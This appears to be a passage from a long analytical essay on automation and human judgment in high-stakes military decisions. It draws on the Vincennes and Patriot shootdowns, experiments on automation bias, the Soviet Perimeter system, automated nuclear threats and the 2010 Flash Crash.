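| Identification code | Only a code of the type that airliners use | Also a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
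| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to about 12,400 feet just before the captain fired | Descending, to about 7,800 feet by one operator's recollection |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, three or four miles off the centre line | Veering off its route into an attack position |

The codes come from transponders, radios that reply to a radar's query. One operator queried the airliner soon after take-off and saw the military code once. His equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, so it may have kept querying the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the reply could have come from a fighter on the ground. He announced an F-14, and several people in the control room treated the identification as settled.

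Fogarty's team could not fully explain the reports of a descent. The sailor who made most of them had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. He used every pause on the voice circuit to repeat his warning, and towards the end he was shouting. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of what is happening unconsciously reject or distort evidence that does not fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he did not because he trusted the men who were reporting it.

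Aegis may have added to the confusion. It first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match a report from another American ship. About three minutes later, data from a British ship used the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the *Vincennes* briefly called up the old number, and his console showed an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two crewmates later remembered the airliner flying at almost exactly that speed. This may be a coincidence, but reusing the number within minutes made it easy to confuse the two aircraft. The ship's large screens, which the captain used, could not display altitude in real time.

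Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He told his headquarters he would shoot when it came within 20 miles, and headquarters agreed but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles he waited, because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, one of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was heeling in a sharp turn. Two crewmen kept pressing buttons for commands the system could not yet accept. In the last minute, with the aircraft about ten miles away and no answer to his warnings, he decided to fire.

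Rogers did deliberate, and his deliberation delayed the launch for a minute or two. But he was working from false reports, while consoles a few feet away showed the accurate numbers.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles to the east, tracked the same aircraft. Some of its crew identified the flight as civilian. Its captain judged that the plane was no threat because it was at 11,000 feet and would not pass close to his ship, nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. He then turned his attention to another plane. Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain what happened on the *Vincennes*, although the *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gunfight.

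### Why Iran did not believe it

The Pentagon's first account of the shootdown contained errors that made the airliner look like an attacker. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

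Iran has maintained that the United States shot the plane down intentionally, and that even a misidentification would have been reckless enough to be an international crime. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

Tehran had reasons for its suspicion besides hostility. The ship that fired was one of the most advanced in the world, the flight was a scheduled one, and the first American explanation had been false. Washington's response to the inquiry probably added to the suspicion. Crowe called the shootdown an accident but mainly blamed Iran, partly for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, also said nobody in the Navy would face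 discipline. Five years earlier, the Americans had been just as unwilling to excuse the Soviet pilot who shot down the Korean airliner.

The shootdown was a mistake about the target that looked to Iran like an intentional attack. Iran did not widen the war in response, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was ready to enter the war against them. A government that is already exhausted may back down when it mistakes an accident for an attack.

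### Patriots in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile. According to a press report on the British inquiry, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the transponder that should have identified the plane as friendly had failed, and a power failure had disabled the cockpit light that would have warned the crew. Believing they were safe, the crew began a rapid descent towards their base about 16 miles, or one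 minute's flying time, from the battery.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the people nominally supervising the weapon never decided to fire it.

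Between those two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 made the opposite error. The Register (2004) recounts how his equipment alerted him that a radar was targeting his plane. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery that had detected a possible target, but the pilot assumed it was Iraqi, and that one mistake was enough for him to fire a missile at the battery. A television reporter with the battery said that everyone there thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

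The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system for exchanging identification codes had performed very poorly. It had also done so in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft, so a crew could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot was built to cope with heavy missile attacks and worked largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust its software.

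An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) suggests that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of other aircraft. A crew in that position can formally veto an engagement but has little independent knowledge on which to base the decision.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarized the board's finding as too much autonomy, which is fair but incomplete. The board also proposed better identification and more information from outside the battery. These proposals matter at least as much, because an operator who sees only the label "missile" and has a minute to decide will not do much better than the software that supplied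 the label.

### Do machines reduce error?

| Case | Who was right | Time available | Did the other side take it for an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Petrov was right and the satellites were wrong | About five minutes for Petrov, of a flight time of about half an hour | There was no attack to judge, and the incident became public only in the 1990s |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis measured correctly and the crew misreported | About four minutes for Rogers, with less than one at the end | No, Iran called it intentional |
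| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | The software was wrong and the crews did not correct it | About one minute for the Tornado | Yes, but the victims were allies |

The *Vincennes* case is the best evidence for automation. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy had feared the inquiry would blame Aegis, but that the inquiry blamed the crew. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

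The inquiry into the 1988 shootdown found that Aegis had recorded the airliner's transponder code, speed and climb correctly. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, which people still had to do. The code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same type of code. A standing order also required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

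It is therefore doubtful that a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. It would not have wrongly registered a dive. But if its programmers had turned the standing order into a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would have fired too, possibly at 20 miles, where Rogers held back. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. More accurate sensors would not have corrected the rule's assumption that such an aircraft was hostile.

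In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy then made it clearer to captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. A captain who is readier to fire is less likely to lose sailors as the *Stark* did, but more likely to shoot down an airliner like Iran Air 655. Automation can reduce both risks only if it identifies targets more accurately, rather than just firing sooner.

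In 2003, Patriot's automation helped protect coalition forces but also contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused casualties or damage among coalition forces. Crews working without automation would have struggled to match that record. A single figure for "error" would hide the difference between Patriot's performance against missiles and its role in the airmen's deaths.

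These cases cannot show whether machines or people make more errors overall, because they are famous for having gone badly wrong or nearly so, and nobody counts the routine flights that Aegis and its crews correctly ignored. They do suggest that a second source of evidence helps most when it is independent of the first. Petrov could compare the satellites with the radars and with his own idea of how a war would begin. On the *Vincennes*, four people reported that the aircraft was descending or supported that report, but they may have been repeating one man's mistake, since Crowe noted that they might not have reached the conclusion independently.

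### Why a good alarm is usually false

Some arithmetic helps explain Petrov's judgement and the Patriot's errors. How far to believe an alarm depends on how often the system errs and on the base rate, which is how common real attacks are.

In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month in which Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. Suppose the Patriot software recognised every missile and misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile. It would have classified 99.9 per cent of flights and missiles correctly, but over the month it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. An operator who saw "missile" on the screen would have been looking at a friendly aircraft 82 per cent of the time. True alarms would outnumber false ones only if the error rate were below about one in 4,600.

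The real system did better than this hypothetical one, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. Even so, two of the eleven targets in the board's account were friendly. These calculations are rough because some flights didn't pass near a battery and others passed several.

The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

P(attack | alarm) = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

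where *a* is the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds, *d* is the probability that the system detects a real attack, and *f* is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is none. Take a nuclear warning system that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probabilities of attack below are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

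| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one system gives the alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Ordinary day, two independent systems agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 50% |
| Severe crisis, one system gives the alarm | 1 in 100 | About 91% |

The top row shows why to doubt a lone satellite alarm, and the middle row shows how much a radar can add if its errors have different causes from the satellite's. The bottom row is more troubling because the alarm has become believable only because people already expect an attack, while the machine is as reliable as before. If they are wrong to expect one, the alarm will mislead them.

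The crew of the *Vincennes* had heard warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the American holiday weekend, they were already under attack by gunboats, and fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those aircraft, 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners, so crews learned to expect a warplane. But ships challenged only a small part of the traffic, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's Omani control centre in a single week. The crew did not know the right base rate and had no time to work it out. The inquiry also found no record of an Iranian F-14 ever attacking a ship with bombs.

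An officer can be right to act on an alarm even when base rates make it likely to be false. In the hypothetical Patriot example, an alarm has an 18 per cent chance of being real, so firing is still the better choice if a missile would do more than about four and a half times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile that might carry a chemical warhead could easily meet that threshold. Nuclear retaliation is different, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

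### Experiments on deference

Whether people correct a machine depends partly on how much they trust it. This has become urgent for the American armed forces, which have used AI to speed up targeting in their war with Iran. Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, more directly than inquiries can, because the researcher knows when the machine is wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could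 change their answer. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested or still in training, and the suggestion was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

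Changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice. The result shows who is more willing to defer, but not how often deferring was a mistake.

A later version of the experiment addressed that question more directly. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9 per cent for the survey respondents. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3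 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a survey respondent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure looks doubtful. The study says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly what one would expect if it had counted every easy round with AI advice. In that case, many of the participants counted as averse to the algorithm had agreed with it from the start and had no reason to change their answers.

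The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. They were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

Both experiments also made participants commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Patriot crews didn't have this protection, because the software's label was part of the first thing they saw. The cadets also weren't afraid that a wrong answer would get them killed. Their results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but it depends on what the training teaches. The Patriot crews of 2003 had years of training, in which they learned to trust the software.

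## The Soviet Perimeter system and the automated nuclear threat

Petrov and his superiors had only minutes to judge a warning, because a real attack might have killed everyone who could order a response. In 1985, two years after his false alarm, the Soviet Union brought into service a system meant to retaliate even if all those people were dead. Its official name was Perimeter, and some people called it Dead Hand. The best-known account of how it worked is Thompson's (2009) Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces.

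### From the switch to the rockets

As Thompson tells it, Perimeter was not a hair-trigger device. It would have worked in five steps:

1. During a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is largely dormant.
2. A network of sensors monitors Soviet territory for the tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion produces.
3. If the sensors indicate that a nuclear weapon has gone off on Soviet soil, the system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command, still work.
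4. If the links are dead, the system treats the leadership as lost. It transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If that person decides to launch, command rockets take off. They pass the order to the surviving nuclear forces from the air, since the attack would have destroyed communications on the ground.

A person therefore had to act before any missile flew, but Thompson describes why this might be a weak safeguard. The officer would be isolated underground, with timers running, a checklist in front of him and every sign that an enemy had just destroyed his country. Soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

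The United States had most of the same parts. According to Thompson, it deployed command missiles, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. It never combined them into an automatic retaliation system because it feared an accident.

### What is uncertain

Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Accounts also differ on a detail that could have determined whether the system handed over authority. In Thompson's version, the system checks whether a line to the General Staff is working, while in the version Horowitz considers most common, it notifies the General Staff of an attack and looks for a response. A general who was alive but undecided would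 keep his authority under the first version but might lose it under the second.

It is also unclear whether Perimeter had a fully automatic mode. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for the RAND Corporation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description would fit both a machine that launches by itself and one that leaves the decision to a junior officer.

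Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that Perimeter was still in place but on lower alert. American and Russian officials were reluctant to discuss it. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." According to more recent research, Perimeter may still be active in some form.

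### Letting leaders wait

Yarynich called Perimeter "very, very nice" because it gave a leader an alternative to launching as soon as his officers told him that missiles were on their way. If he waited and the warning was true, he might die before he could give an order, and his country might never retaliate. If he launched at once and the warning was false, he would start a nuclear war. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, and nobody in the bunker would receive authority to launch. If it was true, retaliation would follow even without him.

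Thompson reports that two of his sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said the Soviets built Perimeter partly to deter themselves. Zheleznyakov said the point was to "cool down all these hotheads", meaning Soviet leaders who might want to launch too early in a crisis.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a leader thinks that an alarm is real with probability *p*. If it is real and he waits for the first explosions, his forces will still manage to retaliate with probability *s*. He attaches a value *V* to retaliating after a real attack, and a cost *C* to launching at a country that has not attacked. Launching at once looks better to him only if

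p × (1 − s) × V > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alarm sounds during a severe crisis and is about 91 per cent likely to be real, as in the earlier example of a good warning system. The values of *s* below are invented.

| Chance of retaliating after waiting | The leader launches at once if he values retaliation at more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | About a ninth of the cost of a mistaken launch |
| 90% | About the same as the cost of a mistaken launch |
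| 99% | About ten times the cost of a mistaken launch |

A leader who has only a 10 per cent chance of being able to retaliate if he waits might launch on an alarm even if he cares far more about avoiding a mistake than about retaliating. Hardly any leader would do so if that chance were 99 per cent. The higher chance does not help him tell a true alarm from a false one, but it lets him wait to find out before he decides.

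This works only to the extent that Perimeter raises *s*. The system guarded against the death or isolation of the people who could order retaliation, but it did not protect the missiles themselves. If an American first strike could have destroyed most of them in their silos, a Soviet leader would have had much the same reason to launch early with or without Perimeter.

### Faster warning and safer forces

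Horowitz shares the hope that software could recognise a missile launch sooner and give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles have taken from them. But there has never been a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones, which Horowitz acknowledges makes errors more likely. He also worries that a future Petrov might trust it too much. New weapons may use up the time the software saves, too. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, reduce this to less than ten.

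Horowitz argues mainly that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. By this reasoning, the United States, with its missile submarines, has little need for automatic retaliation, while North Korea or Pakistan might find it more tempting. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, had already applied similar reasoning to Russia. He argued that even cutting the warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

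Vulnerability may not fully explain Perimeter. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear policy, says in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to use the weapons. Horowitz allows for a similar motive, since authoritarian leaders often distrust their soldiers and an algorithm would reduce how many people could disobey a launch order. Such a leader might automate even if his submarines were perfectly safe.

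Submarines may not stay safe either, because AI could help an adversary pick them out from the noise of the ocean. It could also help track mobile missile launchers on land. Horowitz doubts that this will threaten a second strike soon, since the sensors would need much better batteries and communications, and a launcher can move before a weapon arrives. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and does not think anyone can count on hiding vessels as large as submarines for even the next five to ten years. If he is right, AI will weaken the confidence that Horowitz expects to keep states cautious.

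### False triggers and a secret deterrent

Barrett names three main ways an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia could start: Dead Hand could falsely indicate an attack, an early-warning system could raise a false alarm, or a conventional war near Russia could escalate.

Perimeter's sensors detected explosions rather than rocket exhaust, so sunlight on clouds could not trigger them as it had triggered the satellites behind Petrov's false alarm. The system also checked whether its communications with the General Staff still worked. But the two tests were less independent than they appear. If terrorists had set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow during a crisis, or a Soviet warhead had exploded there by accident, the explosion would have triggered the sensors and might also have cut the lines to the General Staff. Both tests would then have indicated an American attack, although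 there was none.

Faults can also arise in the equipment that connects the sensors. Barrett recalls that in 1980 a faulty computer chip at the North American air-defence command indicated that missiles were heading for the United States. Comparing satellite data with radar data does not catch such an error, because neither the satellites nor the radars caused it. Perimeter's designers faced the same difficulty in a system they could never test under real conditions.

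Perimeter was also kept secret at first. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates the system to 1985 and calls it an open secret only from 1993. For most of that time, nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about it, so it could not deter an American planner who hoped to win a war by killing the Soviet leadership. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets make the same mistake, switching on their doomsday machine before they have told anyone about it.

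If Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were right about its purpose, a secret Perimeter could still have stopped Soviet leaders from launching on a doubtful warning, because they knew it existed. But the system was also meant to deter the Americans, which required making it public. Keeping it secret made the American attack that it was meant to answer slightly more likely.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to detect an attack and order a response. McGuire disagrees. He says the United States already has plans and backup systems for an attack that kills its leaders, and trains its crews extensively to carry out a president's order. Removing the human decision would therefore add a large risk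 for a small benefit. His case is stronger as long as American submarines remain hard to find, because an attacker who destroyed Washington would still have to expect retaliation from the sea.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Perimeter was a defensive system, but a government could also automate a nuclear threat to protect its conquests. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why this might work. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, as it would have been in 1962, but that would not stop a computer unless somebody had programmed it to take retaliation into account. A leader who hands over the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve. Automating the threat is a more extreme version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something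 to chance".

To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, in the UK and elsewhere in Europe, at the first sign that the alliance was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order.

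| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament (MPs), October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
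| Perceived chance that Russia uses them by mistake, even if NATO holds back | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

Automation affected people's behaviour less than their beliefs. In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported defiance whichever threat they read about. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to provoke its targets, making them see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending. They found no significant effect on either view, possibly because any nuclear threat already alarmed people.

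The first study told some participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this detail from the second study because a real system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a clear effect on whether they would back down.

The MPs responded differently. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out or to fire by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify retreat to voters. Either could be true, but the experiments set out to test a different theory, that people back down because they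 believe the machine will fire.

The MPs' study is also the least reliable of the three. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes good use of a small sample but draws attention to the one difference between the versions. The results matter because MPs are closer to the decision than the public is, but the study shows much less than the first about whether automation makes a threat believable.

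The results on accidents weaken the theory further. A threatened government gains from backing down only if doing so makes an attack less likely. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by more than 13 points if it did not. On those averages, automation made both choices look more dangerous without giving NATO any more reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to give in. That makes sense if Russia would then switch the system off. If Russia left it running to guard Estonia, NATO would still face the risk of a mistaken launch after conceding.

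A real government would also have to convince its rivals that the machine existed. In the experiments, intelligence agencies had confirmed it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that verification would be extremely hard, since no state would share its source code for fear of revealing a weakness. If an automated threat is useful, states have a reason to bluff about having one. The article argues that the target may back down even if it only suspects that the system is real.

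### A signal that ends signalling

If Putin announced that he had switched on an automatic launch system, he would send a strong signal that he cares enough about Estonia to risk Russia's destruction. But once the system was running, further signals could not affect the decision to launch, because he would have handed that decision to software that NATO cannot bargain with.

Suppose NATO decides to give way, but a squadron takes off under the previous day's orders before the news reaches its base. If Putin were in control, he might hear of NATO's decision and let the aircraft turn back, much as Khrushchev overlooked the American plane over Siberia in 1962. The automated system detects strike aircraft, the condition its programmers set, and launches. Putin made the threat deliberately, and to NATO the launch would look exactly like the punishment he had promised, but neither side would have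 chosen it after NATO had conceded.

Perimeter and the imaginary Russian system both automate nuclear weapons, but they have opposite effects on deliberation. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, which gave leaders a reason to hold fire while they checked a warning. The Russian system responds to aircraft and conventional missiles before any nuclear weapon has gone off, leaving no time to check. The effect of automation on a crisis depends heavily on what triggers the system and whether people can still stop it.

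### Deciding in advance

Perimeter supports the view that automation only moves a decision earlier. Its designers decided in advance what would count as evidence of an attack. An official had to judge a crisis serious enough to switch the system on, and an officer had to decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that people must design any automated launch system, activate it and, if the design allows, choose not to override it.

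AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. It says that elected leaders would not trust AI with the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Perimeter does not refute this, because it took authority from the Soviet leaders only when they appeared to be dead or cut off. But it shows that an authoritarian government would arrange for a nuclear launch that it could not control at the time.

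Each of these decisions relied on different information. The designers chose a procedure years before they could know which crisis it would be used in. The official who switched the system on would know about the crisis, but not about the explosion that followed. The officer in the bunker would know there had been an explosion, but perhaps not who had caused it. Even if each of them deliberated, nobody might ever weigh all the facts together.

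If one American missile, launched by mistake, destroyed the headquarters of the Soviet General Staff, the American president could call Moscow at once to explain and to offer Soviet inspectors access to his missile bases, but nobody would answer. Perimeter would detect the explosion and the loss of communications, then give an officer the authority to launch. The generals in Cuba who shot down the U-2 lacked the authority to make that decision. The officer would have it, but like them he would not know what the two governments might have agreed.

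Whether the officer's launch counts as an accident depends on whether one looks at his decision or the decision to build Perimeter. If the Americans had attacked on purpose, Soviet retaliation would have been what the system's makers wanted, so it would make no sense to call it an accident. If the Americans had launched by mistake, the officer would still have acted on purpose and within his orders. But the makers built Perimeter to answer an American attack, and nobody had considered whether to fight a war over an American error.

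An advance decision can also be recent. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, imagines a president several decades from now approving a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the individual targets without further approval. That president would know far more about the war than Perimeter's designers did. But if the enemy offered to surrender halfway through the attack, the weapons would keep acting on the earlier approval until somebody recalled them. Vaddi adds that no American nuclear weapon works this way now.

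### Who has pledged human control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed themselves to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons:

- The United States did so in its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.
- Britain and France adopted versions of that commitment in the same year.
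- China joined the United States in a simpler statement in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met.

McGuire recalls suggesting a pledge at the White House in mid-2021 and hearing defence officials ask why anyone would let AI make the decision.

Vaddi, who worked on the matter in government, would not call the Chinese statement an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he counts as a success by the standards of arms control with China. American policy has since become firmer, with section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calling for a human in the loop. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the policy had not changed and nobody was considering a change.

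Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia, the country with a history of partly automated retaliation, had made no such pledge. Their list of states that have made one does not include India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, though they do not present it as complete. In August they were still calling for a binding treaty against automated launch, and they conceded that other states might find it impossible to verify compliance.

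The pledges also do not exclude AI from nuclear command altogether, and McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to try, because he expects AI to improve early warning. A president could therefore make the final decision alone, based on a warning that only a machine had assessed. The phrase "human in the loop" also does not specify which human. Perimeter's was an officer in a bunker with a checklist, if Yarynich described the system correctly.

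## The 2010 Flash Crash as a model of war between automated systems

Perimeter belonged to one side and was built to respond to an enemy's attack. A flash war would need automated systems on at least two sides, and nobody has yet documented such a war. Writers who warn of flash wars usually begin with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes while trading programs reacted to each other's orders.

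### What happened on 6 May

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

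At 2:32 a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. A New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm used a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

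High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much for long, probably bought the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them. This added to the volume of trading, which made the fund manager's program sell faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7 per cent, and offers to buy dropped below 1 per cent of their morning level.

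At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund manager's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest over the next few minutes, while the price was climbing. Its selling therefore cannot explain the crash unless we also consider how other traders reacted to it.

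The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' programs stopped at preset limits so that people could look at what was happening. Those people could not tell whether the prices were real, the data were faulty or a catastrophe they had not heard about had occurred. Many firms withdrew from the market, and with so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. After trading closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

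The futures market moved too fast for anyone to deliberate. In the share market, people had time to think, and each firm's sensible decision to stay out made the collapse worse.

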